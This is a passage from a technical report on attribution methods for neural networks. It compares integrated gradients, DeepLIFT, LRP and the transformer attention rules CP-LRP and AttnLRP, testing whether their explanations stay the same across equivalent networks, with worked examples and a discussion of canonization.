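At (3, 1), both output 1, and neither has a switching point there. The reported attributions, with a baseline of (0, 0) for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, are:

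| Method | Network f: x₁, x₂ | Network g: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for f and g because the two networks have the same gradient at almost every point on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). That gradient is zero on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second. Multiplying each input by its average gradient gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5.

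DeepLIFT's Rescale rule reproduces the reported figures. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises steadily from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. This is also the fraction of the line where the ReLU is active. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, so the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5.

In g, the input to the outer ReLU starts at 0, dips to −1/3, returns to 0 halfway along the line and ends at 1. The outer ReLU is again on for only half of the line, but its input and output both rise by 1 between the endpoints, so Rescale assigns it a multiplier of 1. The output of the inner ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from 0 to 2 while its input rises from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The contribution of x₁ is therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2, and that of x₂ is −1.

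The figures for LRP depend on the bias convention. Under the ratio rule, the outer ReLU passes its whole contribution of 1 to the sum inside it, in both networks. We can then calculate the rest:

- Network f, bias left out: the inputs' summands are 3 and −1, which total 2. The contributions are 1 × 3/2 = 1.5 and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5.
- Network g, bias left out: the summands are 2 and −1, which total 1, so they keep these values. ReLU(x₁ − 1) passes all of its 2 to x₁, so the contributions are 2 and −1.
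- Network f, bias counted: the summands are 3, −1 for the bias and −1 for x₂, which total 1. The contributions are 3 and −1, and the bias keeps −1.
- Network g, bias counted: ReLU(x₁ − 1) gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. The 2 divides into 3 for x₁ and −1 for the bias, so the contributions are again 3 and −1.

Leaving biases out of the denominator reproduces the reported LRP figures exactly, while including them removes the disagreement, as expected from the regional argument. So the counterexample is valid against DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that omits biases, but not against the ratio rule with biases in the denominator.

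Sundararajan and colleagues also give a general reason for the failure. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so the result doesn't depend on how a function is broken into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say the chain rule fails for the ratios of finite changes used by methods like LRP and DeepLIFT. To show this, they compare the ratio for two steps taken together with the product of the ratios for each step. But the intermediate change cancels in that product, so the two quantities are equal for a simple chain. The failure appears when a unit combines several inputs that must share the credit, as in g. When biases are counted, the ratio rule avoids this failure because f(z)/z is the derivative of a ReLU, and derivatives obey the chain rule.

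This defence conflicts with sensitivity, another requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues set. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. They say LRP meets this requirement because its large steps avoid flat regions. The ratio rule with biases counted does not meet it. In their own example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but at x = 2 the ReLU is off, so x contributes nothing and the bias gets all the attribution. Leaving the bias out doesn't help, because the only remaining summand at the output is 0 and its share is undefined.

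### Networks without biases

Without their biases, f and g are the same network, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1), the ratio rule, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give contributions of 3 and −1, which add up to the output of 2. The three methods agree in every network of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximum units without biases, if the baseline is zero and the input is not a switching point.

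Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number α multiplies every hidden value by α too, so no ReLU turns on or off and no maximum unit selects a different input. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, except zero itself. Its average along the line is the gradient at the input, so integrated gradients equals gradient × input, which equals the ratio rule.

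If DeepLIFT's reference input is zero and the network has no biases, every hidden unit is zero at the reference. The Rescale multiplier Δy/Δz is then f(z)/z, as in the ratio rule, which Ancona and colleagues prove in the second half of Proposition 3. Rescale doesn't cover maximum units. For those, Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient, as the published DeepLIFT software does, and this again gives the credit to the largest input.

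Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove more generally, in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, that if F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α, with k at least 1, then integrated gradients from zero equals gradient × input divided by k. Networks without biases have k = 1, including those with average pooling, skip connections, or ReLU variants that have a different slope on each side of zero. The attributions then satisfy implementation invariance and sensitivity, add up to the output, and take one backward pass instead of the roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations that integrated gradients normally needs.

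The speed matters to Hesse and colleagues because they want to use attributions during training. An attribution prior is a penalty that discourages a network from relying on unwanted features, and it requires a new attribution at every training step. They cite a case in which computing these attributions with integrated gradients made training take thirty times as long.

Removing the biases reduces accuracy somewhat, since it restricts what a network can learn. Hesse and colleagues describe the loss as "surprisingly minor" in the two application domains they tested. A network without biases gives an all-zero image a score of zero, and multiplying an image's brightness by a constant factor multiplies every class score by that factor, so the predicted class can't depend on overall brightness. If the network has a single positive input x, it can only multiply x by a constant, so it can't represent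 a threshold such as ReLU(x − 10).

We also cannot use this to explain a network that already has biases. Deleting them from f and g changed the output at (3, 1) from 1 to 2, so the resulting explanation describes a different function. Instead, one has to train the network without biases from the start. The choice of which pixel value counts as zero then matters more, because the network has no biases with which to compensate for a shift in the pixel scale.

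### Landecker's test with maximum units

The network in Landecker's experiment with ∨ and ∧ shapes, described earlier, had no biases. Its five layers were:

1. Edge detectors for four orientations, at every position in the image.
2. Maximum units over 4 × 4 neighbourhoods of the edge detectors.
3. Weighted sums over 5 × 5 neighbourhoods of the second layer, half of them built to respond to a ∨ and half to a ∧.
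4. Two maximum units, which recorded the strongest ∨ response and the strongest ∧ response anywhere in the image.
5. A linear classifier that used only these two numbers.

In the 20 positive and 20 negative training images, Landecker placed each shape at random, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 20%. The test image contained both shapes, and its heat map showed the ∨ in red and the ∧ in blue.

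Landecker presents this as empirical support for his linear theorem. The theorem is already proved, but it doesn't cover maximum units, while the regional argument does. Away from ties, the heat map is gradient × input, and any equivalent network of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximum units would produce the same one if biases count in the denominator. Integrated gradients from an all-zero image would also produce it. The experiment adds a comparison with a known answer, since the classifier's only inputs were the two shape responses.

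The heat map is useful for finding large errors. Red patches on the noise, or a blue ∨, would have shown that something was wrong with the method or the code. But a reader can't check the individual numbers by eye. The colours were uneven along the strokes of both shapes, which Landecker attributes partly to edge detectors that received no credit because a neighbour had a larger value in the second layer. That is plausible, but an incorrect division of credit within the ∨ could look just as uneven.

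The position of the colours is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each of the two final maximum units passes its contribution only to the location with the largest value, and the unit there is connected only to a patch of the image around the shape. Any rule that passes contributions this way would therefore put the credit in roughly the right place. If the rule also kept the classifier's signed summands, it would get the signs right too, even if it divided the credit badly in the earlier layers.

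The data also allow more than one strategy, because both shapes consist of two diagonal strokes. A classifier could ignore most of each stroke and use only the direction of the corner, down or up. For such a classifier, a heat map that coloured the whole ∨ would look convincing but be wrong. Landecker largely excluded this possibility by building the shape detectors into the network, which is not possible for networks that learn their own features.

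We need at least two heat maps to test whether an explanation depends on how the network is written. We could compute one from the original network and another after replacing each 4 × 4 maximum with nested 2 × 2 maxima, or after building the maxima from ReLUs, and then subtract one heat map from the other. Away from ties, the ratio rule should give a difference of zero at every pixel, apart from rounding errors. We can check this without judging what the network should have learned.

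## Products, attention and other nonlinear units

At a given input, a ReLU or a maximum unit acts like a set of fixed weights, so equivalent networks built from these units give the same contributions wherever no unit is at a switching point. Units that square, exponentiate or multiply don't act this way, so two additive networks can compute the same smooth function and still get different contributions from the ratio rule. Landecker had no general theorem for additive networks. The worked examples in this section are this report's own, except the product of three numbers, which comes from You and colleagues.

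### Two additive networks that multiply

No single additive unit can multiply two inputs, but a network of additive units can. For positive inputs, there are at least two ways to do it:

- Logarithm network: x₁x₂ = exp(log x₁ + log x₂).
- Square network: x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

At (2, 8), both networks output 16. In the logarithm network, the exponential unit has only one input, so it passes its whole contribution of 16 to the sum inside it. That sum is log 2 + log 8, and log 8 is three times log 2 because 8 = 2³, so the two logarithms receive 4 and 12, which they pass on to x₁ and x₂.

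The square network has two hidden sums, and the ratio rule gives:

| Hidden sum | Value | Summand in the output | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 10 | 25 | 25 × 2/10 = 5 | 25 × 8/10 = 20 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −6 | −9 | −9 × 2/(−6) = 3 | −9 × (−8)/(−6) = −12 |
| Total | | 16 | 8 | 8 |

So x₁ gets 4 in one network and 8 in the other, although the contributions add up to 16 in both.

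The square network splits the product equally between the factors, while the logarithm network splits it in proportion to their logarithms. The logarithmic split makes sense if we measure each factor against 1. At (0.5, 8), for example, it assigns −2 to 0.5 and 6 to 8. The share for 0.5 is negative because replacing 1 with 0.5 makes the product smaller. The equal split makes sense if we measure against 0, since setting either factor to 0 makes the product 0. Neither split is wrong, but which one the ratio rule produces depends on how the network computes the product.

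The disagreement does not come from a hidden constant in the logarithm network, where log 0 is undefined and exp(0) is 1. It also occurs for the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals exp(s) − 1, where s = log(1 + x₁) + log(1 + x₂). Both log(1 + x) and exp(s) − 1 are zero at zero. At (1, 3) the output is 7. The logarithms are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the contributions are 2.33 and 4.67. Adding x₁ and x₂ to the square network gives the same function, but the contributions are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

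This happens because the ratio rule uses f(z)/z where the gradient uses the slope f′(z), and the two differ for these units. For the exponential at z = 2.77, the ratio is 5.77 and the slope is 16. For a square, the ratio is z and the slope is 2z, so the ratio is always half the slope. As a result, equivalent networks in a small class of nonlinear networks do agree. If a network has only weighted sums and squares, no biases, and the same number of squares on every path, the ratio rule gives gradient × input, halved once for each square on a path. Equivalent networks of this kind get the same contributions because they must have the same number of squares per path, since doubling the inputs multiplies the output by a power of 2 that depends on that number.

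Transformers, the networks behind most language models, often use a smooth relative of the ReLU called GELU. At z = 1, its ratio of output to input is 0.84, but its slope is 1.08. For such one-input units, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule as the ratio rule, so the region-by-region argument for ReLU networks doesn't cover GELU networks. Without that argument, explanations of two equivalent GELU networks aren't guaranteed to agree, though this alone doesn't prove that they will disagree.

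### Radial basis units

The first network that Landecker and colleagues explained was HMAX, an image classifier loosely modelled on the visual cortex. Its layers alternate between maximum units and radial basis units. A radial basis unit compares its inputs U₁, …, Uₙ with a stored pattern P₁, …, Pₙ, called its prototype, and computes

V = exp(−α[(U₁ − P₁)² + … + (Uₙ − Pₙ)²]).

The unit outputs 1 when its inputs match the prototype perfectly, and the output falls towards 0 as the match gets worse, at a rate set by the constant α. Landecker and colleagues give each input i a share proportional to exp(−α(Uᵢ − Pᵢ)²), with the shares scaled to add up to 1. Inputs closer to their prototype values get larger shares. Landecker acknowledges that this rule gives an additive explanation of a non-additive function and that his guarantees don't formally cover it.

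The rule isn't consistent across equivalent networks. Suppose α is 1, the inputs are (1, 0) and the prototype is (1, 1). The first input matches and the second misses by 1, so the output is exp(−1) = 0.37 and the inputs' shares of the contribution are 0.73 and 0.27. If we add a third input that is always 1, with a prototype value of 1, the output never changes, but the shares become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. With nine such constant inputs, 87% of the contribution goes to them. The original two inputs keep their order within this unit, but if a network has several radial basis units and we add constant inputs to only one, that unit's original inputs lose credit relative to the inputs of the other units.

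This matters in practice with Landecker's settings. Each unit in the second radial basis layer has 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 inputs, covering 49 positions and eight edge orientations. The network scales both the inputs and the prototype to length 1, and α is 5. All the values are positive, so the squared differences add up to less than 2, or less than about 0.005 per input on average. The average weight is therefore at least 97% of the weight of a perfectly matching input. Inputs that match badly can get less than an equal share, but even those that match perfectly can't get more than about 1.03 times an equal share. In this layer, the rule is close to the equal split that already failed on linear networks.

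A radial basis unit isn't additive, but two additive units in a row can compute it exactly. The first adds the squared differences and the second takes the exponential. The ratio rule then applies, but it gives a very different result. The table uses the two-input example and assumes the unit is the output, so its contribution is 0.37.

| Method | Matching input | Input that misses by 1 | Constant |
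|---|---|---|---|
| Landecker's radial basis rule | 0.27 | 0.10 | none |
| Ratio rule on the two additive units | 0 | 0.37 | none |
| Ratio rule, with the perfect-match value of 1 as a constant | 0 | −0.63 | 1 |

The second row is backwards, since it credits the output to the input that lowered it. The third row is more sensible because it measures the drop from a perfect match and assigns all of it to the input that missed, and an added input that always matches gets nothing. But a pattern that matches perfectly also gets nothing, which would make a very odd heat map for an object detector.

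### What the HMAX heat maps are worth

Landecker knew that his proof didn't cover HMAX, so he tested the rule on images first. He trained a classifier on 10 pictures of an L shape and 10 of an inverted L, using two prototypes taken from around the corners of the shapes. The test pictures held nine shapes, including an L and an inverted L. The heat maps coloured the area around the L as evidence for one class and the area around the inverted L as evidence for the other. Like the test with ∨ and ∧ shapes, this is a weak test of the radial basis rule, because the maximum units determine the location and even an equal split would have coloured nearly the same area.

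The main experiment used the classifier of chairs and dalmatians described earlier, which was 94% accurate. Each class had 60 photographs from Caltech101, a standard image collection. Landecker randomly divided them into equal training and test sets, and repeated the division 10 times. The classifier used 1,000 prototypes cropped at random from the training images. Landecker judged by eye, without a quantitative measure, that the background contributed more than the object in 5 of 60 test images.

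Such counts are hard to interpret because the rule splits credit nearly equally. A unit in the second radial basis layer covers a patch about 43 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image. If the patch straddles the edge of a chair, the rule gives the wall behind the chair roughly as much credit as the chair, even if only the chair matched. Contributions far from the object are better evidence, because the patches there lie on the background.

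Landecker's last experiment has stronger support. He trained HMAX to detect animals in AnimalDB, a set of 1,200 photographs, and it classified about 78% of the test images correctly. Some heat maps again favoured the background. He noticed that many of the photographs with animals had blurred backgrounds, while those without animals tended to be sharp all over. This difference would explain why the heat maps favoured the background, and we can check it without trusting them. Blurring the backgrounds of photographs without animals would test whether the classifier uses the blur. The heat maps were useful here for suggesting where to look, which is much easier for a rule than giving correct numbers.

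### How attention works

Products matter more today than radial basis units because transformers depend on them. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. The step that lets tokens exchange information is attention. From each token's vector, weighted sums produce three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network does the following:

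1. It multiplies the token's query by every token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After division by a fixed constant, this gives one score per token.
2. It turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results.

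For example, let the vectors be one-dimensional, with a query of 1, keys of 1.10 and 0, and values of 8 and 4. The scores are 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the attention weights are about 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is about 6 + 1 = 7.

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. In each product, both factors depend on the input. An ordinary weight is the same for every input, so under the linear theorem it counts as part of the network and all the credit goes to the number it multiplies. The theorem does not cover products in which both factors vary.

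Gradient × input can be applied to a product, but its attributions add up to the wrong total. For a product xy, it attributes xy to x and xy to y, which is twice the output. In the example above, its attributions add up to 8.65, although the output is 7. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive the size of this error for an attention head and find an even larger one in LayerNorm, which centres a group of numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. Doubling all of LayerNorm's inputs hardly changes its output, so gradient × input gives them a total of almost zero. In one of their trained transformers, the sum of the gradient × input attributions was almost anticorrelated with the output.

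### Two rules for attention

Ali and colleagues avoid both problems by treating some of the computed numbers as constants. Their method, CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), runs the network, fixes the attention weights, and applies the ratio rule to the resulting weighted sum of value vectors. Queries and keys get no contribution. The method also fixes LayerNorm's divisor. In software, this takes only a few extra commands, after which one computes gradient × input as usual.

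Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this leaves out part of the computation. Their method splits the contribution of every product equally between its two factors. The half that goes to the attention weights passes back through the softmax to the scores, and each score's contribution splits equally between query and key. They approximate the softmax linearly at the actual scores. Since a softmax gives equal weights even when all scores are zero, they argue that the approximation needs a bias term, which keeps part of the contribution.

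In the example, the two methods give:

| Quantity | Value | Drop in output when set to zero | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| First key | 1.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First value | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Second value | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kept by the softmax | | | 0 | 3.09 |

CP-LRP assigns each value relevance exactly equal to the effect of removing it, and assigns none to the query and keys. AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the query and first key, but it halves the relevance of the values and assigns nearly half of the output to the softmax's bias term. AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance locally, as Achtibat et al. themselves point out, although You et al. write that AttnLRP's rules do.

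Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting from a blank sentence and restoring the words in order of attribution. The score is the average probability of the correct class as the words are restored, so it is higher when the important words come early. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Fixing the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing LayerNorm's factor raised it to 0.907, and fixing both gave 0.908, so most of the improvement came from LayerNorm. On the longer IMDB reviews, fixing the attention weights alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. These results give little support for fixing the attention weights in particular.

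Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on several large models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its transformer rules from AttnLRP. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a newer method, DAVE, that takes the other approach and fixes the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics.

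### Regrouping a product

You et al. proved that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. Their example is the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. One network computes it as (x₁x₂)x₃ and the other as x₁(x₂x₃).

In the first network, the last product splits 24 equally between x₃ and x₁x₂, and the inner product splits its 12 equally between x₁ and x₂. The contributions are (6, 6, 12). In the second network, the last product splits 24 equally between x₁ and x₂x₃, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each, so the contributions are (12, 6, 6). Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in either network.

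The effect grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten numbers one after another, the last gets credit for half of the output and each of the first two gets credit for 1/512.

Gradient × input adds up a term for each path from an input to the output. In a network of weighted sums, products and softmaxes, AttnLRP adds up the same terms, but halves a term each time its path passes through a product. Here gradient × input gives 24 to every input. In the first network, x₃ passes through one product and is attributed 12, while x₁ and x₂ pass through two and are each attributed 6. Regrouping changes the attribution because it changes how many products lie on each path. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related form of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified rules at the nonlinear steps.

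This also shows which rewritings are harmless. A trained transformer can encode its queries and keys in many equivalent ways, because only their products affect the attention scores. For example, a query (x₁, x₂) with a key (k₁, k₂) gives the same score as a query (x₁ + x₂, x₂) with a key (k₁, k₂ − k₁). At x = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), both scores are 5. If the contribution assigned to the score is also 5, AttnLRP passes 1.5 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ in both versions, because the gradient is the same and every path still passes through the same number of products.

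A rule for two-factor products that treats both factors alike and preserves the total must give each factor half, so its results depend on how the product is grouped. A rule can be independent of grouping if we drop either condition. Gradient × input gives each factor the full amount, so its total for x₁x₂x₃ is 72 instead of 24. Splitting in proportion to the logarithms preserves the total and gives about 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5 for either grouping, but it treats the factors differently and fails for negative numbers. Integrated gradients from zero gives 8 to each input in both networks, but it uses the whole function instead of a separate rule for each product.

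### The test on linear attention

Like x₁x₂x₃, the output of linear attention is a product of three factors, the queries Q, the transposed keys Kᵀ and the values V. A programmer can compute it as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), and people do choose between these in practice because one can be much faster than the other for long sequences. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping, so You et al. used linear attention, which omits the softmax.

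They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, which it read as a sequence of 196 tokens. It was right about 85% of the time. They then ran the same trained weights in both orders and measured the correlation between the two attributions for each image:

| Method | Between the two orders | With leave-one-out, in each order |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
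| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37, −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07, −0.07 |

The first column shows whether each method gives the same explanation for the two equivalent forms, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV). Leave-one-out and integrated gradients use only the function, so they must agree exactly. AttnLRP disagrees because its halving depends on the order of multiplication. In (QKᵀ)V, paths through the values are halved once and those through the queries and keys twice. In Q(KᵀV), paths through the queries are halved once and the rest twice. Each pixel supplies all three, so much of the difference evens out when its contributions are added up, which may explain why the correlation is as high as 0.79. That is still a large discrepancy for explanations of a single prediction, given that the two forms differ only in where the brackets are placed.

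The second column shows how well each attribution predicts the effect of setting one pixel to zero. Integrated gradients predicts this poorly, even though its attributions agree perfectly between the two orders. You et al. scaled every attribution to sum to 1 before comparing them. If a raw sum was negative, this would have reversed all the signs, so the negative correlations are hard to interpret. This matters less when comparing the two orders, because their raw sums should be nearly equal.

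### The test on BERT

You and colleagues also compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training for sentiment classification. In a leave-one-out test, they masked each token from attention in turn and correlated the drop in the output with the token's attribution. The results measure agreement with leave-one-out on a single network, so they don't test whether explanations agree across equivalent networks.

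On sentences from SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower score to the softmax rule. They argue that when several attention scores are high but nearly equal, the attention weights look flat and their slopes carry little information, yet removing one token may have a large effect that a linear approximation can miss.

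They switched from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's in only some layers to locate the problem. On SST, switching only layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than switching all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only partly. Switching layer 9 alone raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.28, but switching layer 11 alone lowered it to 0.21.

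Switching to CP-LRP removes the softmax rule and also stops halving the values' contributions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

A low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't prove that an explanation is bad, because an attribution can order tokens better than leave-one-out does when many tokens are removed together. In a second test, You et al. removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two curves. On SST, the gap was 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.78 for leave-one-out. On IMDB, where they removed tokens in blocks of 16, it was 6.36 for AttnLRP, 6.75 for CP-LRP and 3.14 for leave-one-out.

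### What frozen attention weights leave out

Once the attention weights are constants, an attention head is linear in its values. Landecker's theorem then applies to that part of the network, so splitting or merging the weighted sums that produce the values leaves the attribution unchanged. Freezing also removes the dependence on grouping, as long as the same factors stay frozen. If x₁ and x₂ are frozen in x₁x₂x₃, then x₃ gets the full 24 in both versions. The linear-attention test by You and colleagues didn't include CP-LRP, but if queries and keys are frozen in both orders, its two attributions should match.

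The agreement depends on someone choosing which factor to treat as a fixed weight. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 8), freezing x₁ gives contributions of 0 and 16, and freezing x₂ gives 16 and 0. These splits differ as much as two nonnegative splits of 16 can. In standard attention, the softmax output is a natural choice because it looks like a set of weights. In a plain product, neither factor stands out this way, so someone could easily choose differently in two equivalent networks.

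With frozen weights, the attribution also can't explain why the network attended where it did. In the earlier example, a query of 1 gives the value 8 a weight of 3/4 and the value 4 a weight of 1/4. Setting the query to zero makes the weights equal and lowers the output from 7 to 6, but CP-LRP gives the query no credit. It would give the same contributions to a much simpler network whose weights were fixed at 3/4 and 1/4, although that network computes a different function. In a real transformer, a word can still get credit through its value, but not for its effect on where other words attend.

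Even the credit for the values can mislead if we read it as the effect of removing a token. CP-LRP gives the second value a contribution of 1, because 1/4 × 4 = 1. Masking the second token, as You and colleagues did in BERT, shifts all the attention to the first token and raises the output from 7 to 8. The second token was therefore lowering the output by 1, so CP-LRP's contribution has the wrong sign, as does AttnLRP's 0.5.

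*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) handles the growing number of layer types differently, by defining propagation rules for elementary array operations, so that one set of rules covers any architecture built from them. This makes LRP much easier to apply to new models, but it ties the attribution even more closely to how a programmer wrote the computation. If the rule for multiplication is an equal split, moving a pair of brackets in the code is enough to change the explanation.

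## Changing the architecture before explaining the network

If an explanation depends on how a network is written, one remedy is to rewrite the network in a standard form first. Users of LRP call this canonization. They convert a trained network into an equivalent one, apply the propagation rules to that one, and treat the result as the explanation of the original.

Landecker also rewrites networks, but his proof uses the collapsed network only to check the explanation, which still comes from the original layers. In canonization, the explanation comes from the rewritten network, and there is usually no known answer to check it against.

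Canonizing a ReLU network does not change the contributions given by the ratio rule with biases in the denominator, except possibly at switching points, because elsewhere the rule already gives equivalent networks the same contributions. Canonization matters only for rules that give different results for equivalent networks. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability Via Model Canonization* (Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin, 2022) describes the procedure as making use of the rules' "implementation-dependency".

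### Folding batch normalisation

Canonization mostly deals with batch normalisation, a type of layer that makes training faster and more stable by keeping signals within a steady range. During training, it takes each unit's value, subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift β. After training, the average μ and the standard deviation σ are stored constants, so a unit with value z becomes

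g × (z − μ)/σ + β.

This is a weighted sum with one input and a bias. If z is itself a weighted sum with weights wᵢ and bias b, the two steps equal a single unit with weights gwᵢ/σ and bias β + g(b − μ)/σ. Folding means replacing the two steps with this single unit.

Some networks normalise after the ReLU, so no weighted sum comes directly before the normalisation. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) folds the normalisation into the next layer instead. Each weight wᵢ in that layer becomes gᵢwᵢ/σᵢ, and its bias grows by the sum of wᵢ(βᵢ − gᵢμᵢ/σᵢ). The next layer may be a convolution that pads its input with zeros. The original network adds those zeros after the normalisation, so they don't receive the shift, but the folded bias includes the shift everywhere. The two networks then differ near the edges of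 the image unless the padding value changes too.

Other kinds of normalisation, including LayerNorm, can't be folded because the values they normalise by depend on the input. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) presents a separate propagation rule for local renormalisation, which divides a unit's value by a number computed from neighbouring units.

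A single unit shows what folding does to an explanation. Let s = 2x₁ + x₂, and let the normalisation have μ = 6, σ = 1, g = −1 and β = 0, so that its output is 6 − s. At (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1), s is 5 and the output is 1. The folded unit computes −2x₁ − x₂ + 6.

| Rule | Treatment of the normalisation | x₁, x₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | A separate unit | −4, −1 | 6 |
| Ratio rule | Folded | −4, −1 | 6 |
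| z+ | Bypassed | 0.8, 0.2 | none |
| z+ | Folded | 0, 0 | 1 |

Under the ratio rule, the separate normalisation unit passes −5 to s, which splits it 4 to 1 into −4 and −1. The folded unit's summands are also −4 and −1, so the result is the same.

Bypassing the normalisation means passing the contribution through it unchanged. The sum s then receives the whole output of 1, which splits into 0.8 and 0.2. These have the wrong sign, since setting x₁ to zero would raise the output from 1 to 5. The ratio rule gives the same 0.8 and 0.2 if it bypasses the normalisation, so the z+ rule is not the cause.

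Folding removes the wrong signs, but the z+ rule then assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to the inputs, because the bias is the only positive summand in the folded unit.

### What the experiments measured

Guillemot and colleagues compared folding with bypassing on trained networks. They used a z+-type rule in the hidden layers, with biases in the denominator, and judged the heat maps by eye. They considered a map good if it was intensely red on the object's outlines and important shapes, and white elsewhere.

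Guillemot and colleagues tested a network on handwritten digits. It had four convolutional layers, with batch normalisation before each one, and was 99.2% accurate. Folding and bypassing gave nearly the same heat maps. The main difference was that folding put less red inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. They also trained fully connected networks with batch normalisation, which were 97.4% and 98.3% accurate. For these, both treatments highlighted every pixel in the centre of the image, and they call the results unusable.

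The clearest improvement was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network had seven convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation, and was 93.8% accurate. Both treatments gave a good map when the background was plain and very different in colour from the object. When the background was varied, as in the pictures of a frog, a horse and a deer, bypassing gave poor maps, and folding separated the object from its surroundings much better.

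This is reasonable evidence against bypassing, which throws away part of the network's calculation. It is weaker evidence that the folded maps are faithful, because judging them by eye measures how plausible they look. The experiment also didn't compare folding with treating the normalisation as a separate unit, which would show how much the form of the network affects the explanations.

Motzkus and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with quantitative tests on two image classifiers with batch normalisation, VGG-16 and ResNet18, and reported that canonization improved the attributions. This improvement is also evidence that the attributions depend on how the network is implemented. Canonization leaves the function unchanged, so a method that satisfied implementation invariance would score the same before and after it.

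The meaning of such an improvement depends on the score. In *Playing the network backward*, tests that alter pixels in order of attribution favoured the ε rule on VGG-16 and the γ rule on ResNet-50, but a different method had the best localisation score on both networks. A canonized map could therefore improve on one score and get worse on another.

A score based on known facts about the network would be more convincing. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* comes closest with a test that disconnects parts of the image, because any attribution to a disconnected part must be wrong. But the test doesn't measure how well a method divides credit among the connected inputs. In the example with 6 − s, x₁ and x₂ are both connected, so attributions of 0.8 and 0.2 would pass the test, and so would −4 and −1.

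Canonization also has practical limits. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) describes Zennit, an LRP package that rewrites the model only temporarily and includes ready-made canonizers for VGG-16 and ResNet. More interconnected networks, such as DenseNet, are harder to rewrite. Each DenseNet layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers and normalises them with its own constants before a ReLU. Folding one of these normalisations into an earlier layer would change the signals that the other layers receive.

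### Which rewritings change the contributions

Folding is one of many ways to rewrite a network without changing its function. The next table shows which rewrites can change the input contributions under each rule, assuming that denominators include biases and are never zero.

| Rewriting | Ratio rule | ε | γ | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | same | same | same | same |
| Positive rescaling | same | can change | same | same |
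| Splitting a unit | same | same | same | same |
| Adding units that cancel | same | same | can change | can change |
| Collapsing linear layers | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Folding normalisation | same | can change | can change | can change |

The entries follow from how each rule forms its shares:

- Reordering units: every rule divides by a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.
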